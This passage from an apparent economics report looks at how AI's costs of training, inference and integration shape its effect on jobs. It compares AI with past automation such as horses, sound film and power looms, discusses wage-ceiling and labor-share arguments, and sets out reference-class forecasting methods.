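Pay is a small part of these costs, at about 15% of MiniMax's spending and 23% of Z.ai's. At Anthropic, pay and all other non-computing costs together came to 30%. The first copy of a model is mostly computing, unlike the first copy of an album, which is mostly the work of musicians and sound engineers. The number of jobs making first copies depends on the share of the cost that goes to workers, so a growing market for models adds few jobs at the companies that make them.

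A model also loses value much faster than a recording. Listeners still pay for songs from the 1960s, but Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 by the start of September 2026 and Fable 5.2 by the middle of November. Training costs the same however many people use the model, but a developer has to pay for training again with each new model to keep its users.

### Inference

Streaming a song one more time costs almost nothing, but every use of an AI model occupies chips that could be doing something else. When Anthropic ran short of computing in the third quarter of 2026, it got $5.0 billion of it, about half its total, through short-term deals that cost much more than its long-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Revenue reached $17 billion, but Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to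 a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributes the loss mainly to the short-term computing and also to a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Suppose a developer has long-term contracts for 100 units of computing at $1 each. Customers want 150 units, so it rents another 50 at $2. Its average cost is $1.33, but one more unit would cost $2 and raise that average. Each extra play of a recording, by contrast, lowers the average cost.

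Even so, customers pay far more than it costs to serve them. Inference accounted for at most a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, or about $3 billion. Revenue was $16.3 billion, so inference took at most about 18 cents of each dollar. Epoch AI's figures imply 60 cents in 2025. Part of the drop may be due to accounting differences, because the earlier estimate relies on press reports and may treat free users differently.

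Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, measures what customers pay. It gives models the same tasks in coding, science and office work, scores the results on an index and adds up the charges. In October 2026, the ten highest-scoring models cost between $0.96 and $13.04 per task.

The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Over 250 working days, the median use comes to $600,000 a year, about four and a half times the median American developer's salary.

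That figure overstates what the computing costs OpenAI, since list prices include a profit margin, and researchers who don't pay the bill have little reason to economize. But when computing is scarce, OpenAI gives up revenue by not selling the same capacity to customers. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* also values researchers' use at list prices. If the median value kept doubling monthly, it would pass $9 million a day within a year, so the pace of growth is unsustainable.

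Failed attempts also cost money. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. If every attempt costs $10, the average cost is about $22 per completed research task, $13 per completed check and $40 per completed coding task. These figures exclude the cost of finding the failures.

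### Cheaper tokens and higher bills

Developers usually charge by the token, a chunk of text that is often a word or part of one. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from these charges and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens, including those the model writes while it reasons. If the price halves and the model uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more.

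Token prices and the cost of a task can therefore move in different directions. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol but needed only a third of the tokens for coding tasks, so those tasks cost about the same, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). With Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut the price of rereading stored text by 75%, yet the average task cost 20% more than with Fable 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026).

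Harder tasks use more computing even when neither the model nor its price changes. GPT-6 Astra cost $1.67 per task on an earlier version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. It cost $6.24 on the October version, which includes long research and programming tasks.

Customers can also pay for a better result on the same task by raising the model's effort setting, which lets it reason for longer. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort for $0.98 a task and 58 at maximum effort for $10.04. By contrast, a theater could not get a better recorded film by paying more for each showing.

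Meanwhile, the cost of any given level of performance falls quickly. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 94 cents per task instead of $6.24, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A firm that kept giving AI the same tasks could therefore have cut its bill by 85% in under three months. A firm that moved from easier tasks on GPT-6 Astra to harder ones on GPT-6.2 Sol would have paid about 44% less per task, so its total bill would have risen only if it also did at least 1.8 times as many tasks.

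Most customers seem to have increased their use by much more than that. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, so customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

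Bessen's theory depends on this kind of response, where total spending on something rises as it gets cheaper. But the models also improved over the year, so the growth doesn't measure the price elasticity of demand for AI. And the extra money goes to computing, which uses very little labor.

### Integration, and a study that has aged

Integration is the hardest of these costs to measure because firms rarely report it separately from their other spending on technology and staff. It affects how much work a firm must automate to save money. For example, if a firm pays workers $5 to process a claim, an AI system could do it for $1, and integration costs $200,000 a year, the system saves money only above 50,000 claims a year.

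Svanberg and colleagues estimated such thresholds in 2024 for computer vision, systems that interpret images. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by some of the same researchers, gives the example of a bakery. Checking ingredients takes about 6% of a baker's time, so a shop with five bakers earning $48,000 each could save about $14,000 a year, far less than a vision system would have cost.

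"Beyond AI Exposure" (Svanberg et al., 2024) estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the work that computer vision could do, measured by wages. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. But if providers sold each system to a whole industry at competitive prices, the share could reach 88%.

The study describes a period when a firm usually had to pay for a vision system customized to its own task. Firms can now rent general models that interpret images as well as text. Developers bear most of the training cost and spread it over all their customers, which is the arrangement that gave the 88% figure and is now the normal way to buy AI. If the bakery made 6,000 checks a year at $1 each, it would pay $6,000 for inference and have about $8,000 left for a camera and setup.

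Firms still have to pay for integration. Someone has to decide which flour to reject, connect the system to the bakery's orders and take responsibility when it is wrong. Coding agents can write some of the connecting software, but people may first have to organize the documentation for them, as OpenAI's engineers did. Much of the integration cost therefore still goes to paying people. The amount of work depends much more on how many firms adopt AI and how often they change systems than on how many tasks the AI then does.

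### Why firms may stop short of full automation

Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a firm either automates a task fully or leaves it to people. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, also let the firm choose any degree of automation in between.

Their model compares the cost of accuracy with the labor that accuracy saves. They estimate the cost from experiments that vary the amount of data, the number of training steps and the size of a vision model. All three have diminishing returns, so each gain in accuracy costs more than the one before.

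The estimate of labor saved uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions someone would need to find the right answer. Choosing among eight equally likely answers, for example, takes three questions. A more accurate AI leaves the worker less uncertainty to resolve, and therefore less work.

A firm raises accuracy until the next gain would cost more than the labor it saves. If even a basic system costs more than it saves, the firm doesn't automate at all. If the system reaches the accuracy the task requires while each gain still saves more than it costs, the firm automates the task fully. Otherwise, it automates part of the task and keeps people for the rest.

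As a simplified example, suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year in wages for a task, and halving the share of the work left to people doubles the cost of the AI.

| Work left to people | Cost of AI | Wages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $8,000 | $50,000 | $58,000 |
| 20% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 10% | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 5% | $80,000 | $5,000 | $85,000 |

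The firm does best to automate 80% of the work, because automating another 10% would save $10,000 in wages but add $20,000 to the cost of the AI.

In this example the AI costs $4,000 divided by the share of work left to people. Total cost is lowest when that share is √(k/W), or 20%, where k is the $4,000 and W is the wage bill. If AI becomes four times cheaper, the share falls only to 10%.

Li and colleagues apply their full model to 420 tasks in 263 occupations, with accuracy requirements from a survey of 3,778 people who know the work. They find that individual firms could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks, mostly through partial automation. The earlier figure of 23% is not directly comparable because it was based on automating each task either completely or not at all.

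The share worth automating rises sharply when one system serves every firm that does the same task. In the simplified example, if 100 firms with a combined wage bill of $10 million share a system, the cheapest share to leave to people falls from 20% to 2%.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome. Their result on shared systems makes this less reassuring for workers, because people may keep part of a task indefinitely while that part shrinks to almost nothing.

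However, sharing a model spreads only the cost of accuracy that its developer pays for once. Users also pay for accuracy on every task, through the effort setting. For Opus 5.5, the first 35 points on the index cost about 3 cents each and the next 23 about 39 cents each. Every customer pays this cost again for each task, so it could keep people in work even where firms share the same model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that many tasks can't justify the price of the most expensive models, and this cost may be part of the reason.

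But such a cost curve describes one model at one time. Three weeks after Artificial Analysis published the Opus figures, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 for about what it had cost to score 35 with Opus. A firm that keeps workers because the last gains in accuracy are too expensive may find those gains cheap a few months later.

The model also assumes that workers need less time when the AI leaves less uncertainty. But translators who correct machine drafts often have to read everything, however accurate the drafts are. In such work, a more accurate AI may save little labor until it is good enough for customers to stop checking it. Labor per unit would then stay fairly high for a while and disappear suddenly, instead of declining gradually as the model predicts.

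### How many companies will sell AI

High fixed costs favor large sellers, as the gap between Anthropic's and Z.ai's R&D spending per dollar of revenue suggests. Brookings warns that AI services could become natural monopolies, markets that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Sutton's theory also suggests that only a few firms will lead, because training looks like an endogenous sunk cost, one that firms choose to increase to compete on quality and can't recover.

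So far, the leading models come from a few companies that compete hard on price. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had the five highest-scoring models on the index, followed by Google's. By mid-November, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta offered models that no rival beat on both score and cost per task.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, further limit prices because any company with enough chips can sell access to them without paying for their training. In October the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind the leader, but its developer had not yet released it for download. The best models available for download were 26 points behind. On the previous version of the index, the gap had been three points. The new version added harder and more private tests, so the open-weight models may have been further behind all along.

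Downloadable models can hold down prices for easier tasks much more than for the hardest ones. Only a few sellers offer the best coding agents.

AI developers depend on a few suppliers of computing. Nvidia designs most of the chips they use, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced ones. OpenAI paid nearly half of its $34 billion in 2025 costs to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of OpenAI's accounts. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud service, although Google sells competing models. While computing is scarce, some of the savings from AI will go to these suppliers.

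Long-term contracts could reduce the number of developers. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. It can't cancel 70% of the $630 billion in computing contracts that Tully examines (*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026), but its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). It also plans to set up its own data centers (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026), which would make even more of its costs fixed.

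A developer that has committed to pay for computing even if it sits idle gains by selling it at almost any price above the cost of electricity. If demand falls short of these commitments, AI could become very cheap for a while, and some developers might then fail or merge. A forecaster who assumes that today's competition will continue could be right about falling prices for several years and wrong later.

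### The nearest precedent for each cost

Training a model is most like making a recording. The developer pays once, the whole market uses the result, and additional use doesn't require more of the same work. The comparison is weaker for labor, because musicians did most of the work on a record, and for durability, because a developer has to earn back a model's cost in months.

Integration is most like setting up a power-loom mill. A merchant who switched from hand weavers had to pay for a mill, which was worthwhile only if he had enough cloth to weave. Firms adopting AI similarly need enough work to justify the cost of integration, which probably slows adoption in the same way. But most of the mill's cost was equipment, while much of integration is skilled work, which AI can increasingly do. Custom software is a better precedent for that work, because each firm needs its own version and may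 need only one.

None of the five precedents fits inference. Yarn comes closest, because each additional yard of cloth required more yarn, and the price of yarn limited how cheap cloth could get. Unlike yarn, though, inference does the work itself. A theater's sound equipment replaced workers, but once it was installed, each additional showing cost little.

Inference combines features that were separate in those cases. As with sound film, it uses almost no labor, so higher demand for what AI does alone creates no work for the people it replaced. But inference is not free, so people can keep tasks they do for less than the computing costs, which theater musicians could not. The price of computing determines how many tasks that leaves and limits what people can charge for them.

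## Arguments that no past automation is a guide to AI

In all five precedents, other parts of the economy still had work that only people could do. A theater musician who lost his job in 1929 faced a terrible labor market, but machines couldn't do the other jobs he might apply for. If AI can do nearly all paid work, a translator who retrains as a bookkeeper will have to compete with AI again. Cost structure might then explain how a single trade loses its workers, but no past case would show what happens when all trades lose theirs.

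*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) argues that earlier machines generally left large areas of human work alone or created new ones, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any work people do, might do neither. The loss of new work would matter most. British cotton workers' pay improved only when railways and other industries brought new tasks, which went to people because no machine could do them. From the start, AI could do many of the tasks it creates.

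Work that AI does badly today may not stay safe from automation either. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that machines take over tasks whose results someone can measure, and that pay for these tasks falls toward the cost of computing. Other work earns a premium only until someone can measure its results. If therapists earn well partly because nobody can score a session, a reliable score would let developers train an AI to get better at therapy.

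The blog Jabberwocking argues that optimists rely on a sample of one, because there has been only one true Industrial Revolution. Economists can compare many automated industries, but each automated while other industries still needed people, so the objection is hard to answer for the economy as a whole. Jabberwocking also holds that true AI would, by definition, do any new job better and more cheaply than a person. But an AI that can do a job might need more computing than the worker's wage would buy.

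### Horses and tractors

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1966. Farms, transport and armies still depended on horses in 1910, after decades of rapid technological progress, but by 1960 the American horse population had fallen by 85%. Leontief feared that technology would displace workers in the same way. Unemployment passed 10% in 1982 but then generally stayed far below that level, and most economists now dismiss the comparison.

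*Learning (more) from horse employment history* examines the comparison with horses more closely by starting before 1910, when optimism about demand for horses was justified. A horse can pull 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, yet canals did not reduce the total demand for horses. Railways ruined the coaches that competed with them directly. Between Liverpool and Manchester, 29 coaches a day ran in early 1830 and one in 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Cheap rail travel created work for horses much as cheap yarn had created work for hand weavers.

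Early tractors were a poor substitute for horses. According to a 1915 sales booklet, farms would always keep some horses for light jobs, and even in 1940 most American farms had horses or mules but no tractor. Engines kept improving until they could do almost everything horses did, and by 1950 the horse population was 70% below its peak. A forecaster in 1900 who expected demand for horses to continue because it had been steady for six centuries would have been wrong within a few decades.

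Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, but AGI would weaken this advantage. People can also own machines and vote to tax their owners, so the comparison with horses is more useful for judging what could happen to wages than to living standards.

### The wage ceiling

If a machine does an hour's worth of a person's work for $2, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than $2 for the same output. The ceiling is the full cost of the machine's work, so if someone must also spend $5 worth of time checking the result, an employer would pay up to $7 to a person who does the work reliably.

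Economists often reply with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain by specializing even if one of them is better at everything. The horse essay shows that this gain may not cover the cost of keeping the horse. Suppose a horse can plow one acre a day or haul five tons for a mile, while a tractor can plow five acres or haul 50 tons for a mile. If a farmer has three acres to plow, using the horse for one of them frees the tractor to haul another 10 tons for a mile, which is worth $1 at 10 cents per ton-mile. If the horse's food and shelter cost $1.20 a day, the farmer is better off without it.

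The same reasoning applies to people and computing. Suppose an AI server can write 50 reports or answer 20 customers in an hour, while a person can write one report or answer two customers. The person should answer customers, which saves a tenth of an hour on the server. If the server rents for $20 an hour, an hour of the person's work is worth $2. If computing is so scarce that the server rents for $300 an hour, the same work is worth $30. The person has a comparative advantage in answering customers at either price, but their pay depends on the price of computing.

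*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) builds a theory of AGI on the idea that the cost of doing work by machine caps what people earn for it. In this theory, workers earn the value of the computing they save, so their pay stays above zero as long as computing has other uses. Restrepo also explains why people can't protect their pay by specializing. If AI did all the research and people did all the building, research would expand with the supply of computing while building stayed the same. The shortage of building would hold back growth until it became worthwhile to use machines for building too, and the cost of those machines would then cap builders' pay.

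Some work may never be worth automating. Restrepo calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and suggests hospitality, crafts and live performance as examples. People may keep this work, but they earn less than the computing needed to replace them would cost, because otherwise automating the work would be cheaper.

Nobody knows how long scarce computing could keep the ceiling high. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations a second, enough for only ten thousand to a million brains. But it also estimates that a language model doing reasoning tasks needs at most about 10¹³, and at that rate the same chips could run a billion copies.

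The same paper argues that automating physical work, such as plumbing, takes far more computing than automating office work, so people could keep doing it for a long time, or permanently if the supply of computing stops growing. This would protect some trades and could leave workers a share of total income, but it wouldn't help everyone who works at a desk.

### Could pay fall below subsistence?

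In Restrepo's model, total wages after AGI are at least as high as before, although individual workers can lose. If a group of workers could earn more by producing without AI, as they used to, they would do so, and employers would have to match that pay. But this assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land, energy or minerals, workers producing without AI would have to compete with AI companies for these resources.

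Epoch AI has argued that wages could fall below subsistence because AI that substitutes for people acts like an enormous increase in the number of workers. If other inputs grow more slowly, each additional worker adds less to output, and employers pay everyone less.

Suppose output equals labor to the power 0.6 times other inputs to the power 0.4, a common form in economic models. If AI multiplies the effective workforce by ten and other inputs don't change, the wage falls by 60%. If it multiplies the workforce by a hundred, the wage falls by 84%. The wage doesn't fall if other inputs grow as fast as labor, or if better technology raises productivity enough to compensate, which would take a rise of about 2.5-fold in the tenfold case.

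Labor has been cheap before because something else was scarce. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek argues that land was the bottleneck for most of history and that labor became the scarce input only with the Industrial Revolution. AI could end that scarcity by letting companies manufacture labor.

Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy too, which would limit the damage. Even if it didn't, total income from wages and land would still rise, but that wouldn't help a worker who owns no land and pays rent.

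Low pay would buy more if AI made goods cheaper. A person working 2,000 hours a year at $2 an hour earns $4,000. That might be enough to live on if food and clothing cost almost nothing, but not if rent alone is $6,000. Similarly, horses became cheaper to feed when the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but farmers still had to shelter them and spend time caring for them.

In a reply to readers, the essay on horses gives a simple model in which investors choose between tools that help people work and machines that work alone. If the tools earn a third of the income from human work, wages fall unless the tools improve at least a third as fast as the machines. If the tools improve by 1.5% a year and the machines by 10%, wages fall by about 2.75% a year and halve in 25 years.

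### Two centuries of wages

The optimists' main historical evidence is labor's share of income, the part of an economy's total income that goes to workers. They say it has stayed above half for about 200 years, although machines now do most of the tasks that people did in 1800. Automation made people richer, and they spent much of the extra money on things that still needed workers. Investors also bought more equipment, which raised what each worker could produce.

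The US labor share has recently fallen. It has averaged 55.5% since the start of 2020, compared with 62.4% in the 1980s and 61.7% in the 1990s (S&P Global, 2026). These figures are meant to include benefits such as health insurance, although some optimists blame the fall on poor measurement of those benefits. Still, a drop of about seven percentage points over four decades is far from a collapse.

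Optimists also point out that cities, trade and population growth have exposed less skilled workers to competition from many millions of more capable people, and that these workers' incomes rose anyway. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still needs a secretary because her hours are limited, and that limit keeps the secretary's pay up. Companies can't produce another surgeon on demand, but they can run another copy of an AI whenever they have the chips, so a similar limit applies to AI only while computing is scarce.

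### Work that people want from people

The ceiling doesn't apply when customers want a person to do the work. If someone will pay $60 for a massage by a person and only $5 for one by a machine, the two are different products, and a cheaper machine doesn't necessarily reduce the masseur's pay.

EIG argues that demand for the human touch is common. Restaurants have been able to let customers order and pay on a tablet since 2013, yet the United States still has 1.9 million waiters, and official forecasters expect that number to fall by only 1% over a decade. EIG treats the job as fully automated in theory, but a tablet can't carry plates, so the example is weaker evidence of that demand than it seems.

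EIG accepts that lower cost or higher quality can outweigh the human touch, and that many people's work could become worth less than the lowest wage they would accept. It proposes a wage subsidy, which would help only if employers still had some use for human workers.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas compares AI to the mechanization of farming. As machines made farming more productive, its share of American jobs fell from about 40% in 1900 to under 2%, because people could eat only so much and spent the money they saved on other things. Imas expects AI to shift spending in the same way, toward a "relational sector" of teachers, nurses, performers, craftspeople and others whose involvement is part of what customers are buying.

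Part of the evidence is how spending changes with income. In the research Imas cites, rising incomes account for more than three-quarters of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services, and changes in relative prices account for the rest. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, but the ratio is much higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

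Imas and colleagues also found that people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, couldn't have it. In a separate experiment, being the only copy raised the value of an art print by 44% if a human had made it, but by only 21% if AI had. This suggests that people see AI work as easy to reproduce even when only one copy exists.

Art prints are a favorable case, because buyers often care who made them. Imas says relational work already employs nearly 50 million Americans, but that number includes many teachers and care workers whose jobs no machine can yet do. So the figure doesn't show how many parents would still pay for a human teacher if a machine taught just as well. Restrepo doubts that preferences for human workers are absolute and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist over an AI that matched a team of the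 world's best and was always available.

### Trammell's doubts

Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, first shows that a little demand for human work might be enough to keep labor's share of income high. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of goods that only people can provide, such as live concerts. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction as human ones, and nobody needs the human ones to live. In the table, L stays at 1 while K grows.

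| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending that goes to human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

The share rises because people eventually have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, while concerts remain scarce.

Trammell thinks this is unlikely to happen, mainly because inventors keep finding new things to sell. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, people came to want cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as companies invented other drinks.

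Time also limits demand for human work, because enjoying it usually takes hours that people could spend on something else. Most people would not sit through a dull play even if it were free. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, many people may feel the same about most human performances. Spending on land, legal disputes and military competition could also take money that might have gone to performers.

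Imas replies that Trammell's essay is about what happens to labor's share in the very long run, while Imas's own is about where spending and jobs go as AI makes ordinary goods cheap. Labor's share could fall while relational work remained a large part of the economy. Imas also notes that today's billionaires spend heavily on handmade clothes, art and food.

Trammell answered in the comments that comparing rich and poor people living at the same time leaves out the effect of inventions. The rich have probably spent more on performers than the poor since the Dark Ages, yet people today are hundreds of times richer on average and spend a share close to zero on them. The number of American musicians per person has halved since 1900, which also fits Trammell's account.

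Trammell's argument about labor's share in the long run is stronger, because Imas's comparisons between households can't show the effect of new products. But performers are a small part of what Imas means by relational work. Demand for care and teaching could hold up much better than demand for performers, though there is little evidence either way because no machine has yet been a full substitute for either.

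Total pay can rise even as labor's share of income falls. If the economy grows tenfold and labor's share drops from 55% to 10%, total wages still rise by about 80%. Trammell expects the owners of capital to gain much more, which would concentrate wealth and influence even if most workers were better off.

### Where economists disagree in 2026

David Autor, Martha Gimbel and Anton Korinek debated the future of jobs in the Wall Street Journal in June 2026. In MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, Autor says that technology automates work but also "creates new expertise and new work", and he doubts that human judgment and empathy will lose their economic value. Korinek takes much more seriously the possibility that labor will stop being scarce. Gimbel, who directs Yale's Budget Lab, has emphasized current data. A study she co-wrote in 2025 found no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's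 release.

The Journal also asked 16 economists for forecasts. According to Chandar's *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, all of them expected AI to raise productivity. Five expected a net loss of jobs, eight no change and two net growth. Chandar, Restrepo and Daron Acemoglu were among the five. Tawil counts Acemoglu among those who expect AI to spread slowly, so someone can hold that view and still expect AI to reduce employment.

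People disagree partly about how much human work AI can replace. Furman believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35 staff of the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it. That would still leave work for ten people. Autor's view depends on such remaining work staying valuable, while the argument from horses is that AI may eventually replace it too.

People also disagree about how quickly AI will affect jobs. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect on the American labor market, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's head of economics just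 explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. The evidence so far counts against the one-year end of Amodei's range, but the five-year period doesn't end until 2030.

In Restrepo's model, the speed of automation depends on what is holding it back. If computing is scarce, firms automate gradually, starting with the work that needs the least computing, and total wages rise along the way. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for AI to learn a task, each breakthrough can eliminate jobs suddenly and cut the pay of people who have no other work to move to. Anthropic paid high prices for short-term computing in 2026, which suggests that computing is scarce now, but that could change if the data centers under construction add capacity faster than demand grows.

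Disagreement about what richer people will buy matters most if AI can do nearly all work, because employers would then hire people mainly where customers insist on them. If AI can do only some work, displaced workers can still move into jobs that machines can't do, as they did after earlier automation, even if customers don't care whether a person does the work.

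## Tests of how to choose a reference class

If AI leaves a good deal of work that only people can do, past automation is still evidence about how AI will affect jobs, and a forecaster has to decide which past cases to count. Road and railway planners face the same decision, and some governments require them to follow a set method.

### Forecasts from finished projects

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, which the team estimated would take 18 to 30 months. One member asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. According to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006), the team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

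Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo say that the team first took an *inside view*, reasoning from the details of its own project. The question to the expert prompted an *outside view*, which starts from what happened to similar projects. The expert had known about those projects but hadn't used them in his estimate. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman admits that the expert's informal survey fell short of scientific standards, but it came much closer to the outcome than the team's first guesses.

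Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called *reference-class forecasting*. A planner chooses a class of similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in it. In a class of 172 road projects, 80% overran their budgets by no more than 32%. A planner who accepts a one-in-five risk of overspending therefore adds 32% to the estimate, so a £100 million road gets a budget of £132 million.

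Flyvbjerg finds that rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more and roads 20.4% more. Cost forecasts did not become more accurate over 70 years. New railways also attracted only about half the passengers planners had forecast.

Britain made the method mandatory for major projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 107 projects in Britain and the United States and found that the average British overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Britain also beat its target for the share of projects finished within budget, while the United States, which had not adopted the method, fell short. The comparison over time is imperfect because the 38% comes from an earlier Treasury review, as the government had not kept the older project records. Because a larger budget is easier to keep to, the result is evidence that estimates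 became more accurate, not that projects became cheaper.

The method didn't prevent a notorious overrun on HS2, a British high-speed railway announced in 2011. Its estimated cost rose from an initial £50 billion to £106 billion by 2020, according to *HS2 reveals the pervasiveness of optimism bias in government decision making* (Moran and Shreedhar, 2024). Adding Flyvbjerg's 57% for a cautious rail budget would have raised the first estimate to only about £79 billion.

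*Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review of 61 articles by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, finds that most comparisons favor the method. But some critics think overruns come mainly from complexity and honest error, not from a consistent bias toward optimism. Others object that adjusting a forecast to match past outcomes doesn't explain them. That objection matters more for labor forecasts than for road budgets, which only have to be large enough. A forecaster who doesn't know why theater musicians lost their jobs can't tell whether that precedent applies to translators.

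### Few cases and many ways to sort them

Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the right reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past. Both problems apply to AI forecasts, and forecasting employment adds others.

Even with good data, the choice of class can change the answer substantially. The British scheme counts a guided bus as a road project, so planners add 15% to its budget for an even chance of staying within it. They add 40% for the same chance if the guided bus runs on tracks, because it then counts as a rail project, though the two projects could be very similar. Forecasters who choose between cotton mills and theater orchestras face a much larger gap with less guidance.

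They also have far fewer cases. Suppose that two of five precedents ended with an occupation losing most of its jobs. With no other information, the true frequency of such losses could plausibly be from 15% to 73%. The same proportion among 172 cases would narrow the range to between 34% and 46%. Both ranges assume that the cases are a random sample.

The well-known precedents are a biased sample. Historians write about occupations that collapsed or industries that transformed a country, and few people study a trade in which a new machine changed employment by 5%. Bessen's 271 occupations from the 1950 census avoid this problem because the list doesn't depend on what happened to them later. But such a broad class includes many occupations in which machines did very little.

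When several reference classes are available, people can choose the one that gives the answer they want. Forecasters call this *reference class tennis*. One person cites cotton, the other replies with sound film, and each explains why the other's example doesn't count. Some also have an interest in the outcome. A company that sells AI may benefit from exaggerating what AI can do, and an investor in AI may benefit from reassuring the public about jobs. Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from *strategic misrepresentation*, in which planners deliberately produce the forecast that wins them funding. He expects his method to help little with misrepresentation unless someone holds forecasters to account.

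Forecasters who don't use history have the same freedom. The 2013 Oxford paper estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021) cites a study that found 15% of German workers at high risk, and another that found 12% of Austrian workers did mainly routine tasks. The methods differ as well as the countries. The Oxford paper rated whole occupations, while the German study calculated the share of each occupation's tasks that was routine.

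A forecaster can limit this freedom by writing down the rule for choosing cases before looking at their outcomes. The cost-structure hypothesis has not met that standard, because the five precedents in this report were already famous and their outcomes were known before anyone sorted them by cost.

### A back-test whose answers were known

Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, tries to test a classification that sorts past automation episodes by whether the gains reached most households or the losses of exposed workers outweighed them. The score adds up three effects of automation: extra spending by profit owners, the change in pay for workers in general, and the change in pay for the most exposed workers. A positive score means broad gains.

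For AI, Bayraktar estimates that each dollar of profit adds only 1.6 cents of spending, because the richest tenth of Americans own about 87% of shares and spend little of what they gain. Bayraktar then assumes that workers in general gain 0.5 cents and exposed workers lose 2.5 cents. The total is a loss of 0.36 cents.

| Episode | Score | Result | Source of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Industrial Revolution | 0 | On the boundary | Chosen to fit the slow early growth of wages |
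| Electrification | +0.0764 | Broad gains | Chosen to fit the eventual spread of the gains |
| Computers | 0 | Mixed | Chosen to fit the mixed effects on jobs |
| Industrial robots | −0.0075 | Losses outweigh gains | Published estimates for pay and employment |
| Generative AI | −0.0036 | Losses slightly outweigh gains | Spending estimate and assumed changes in pay |

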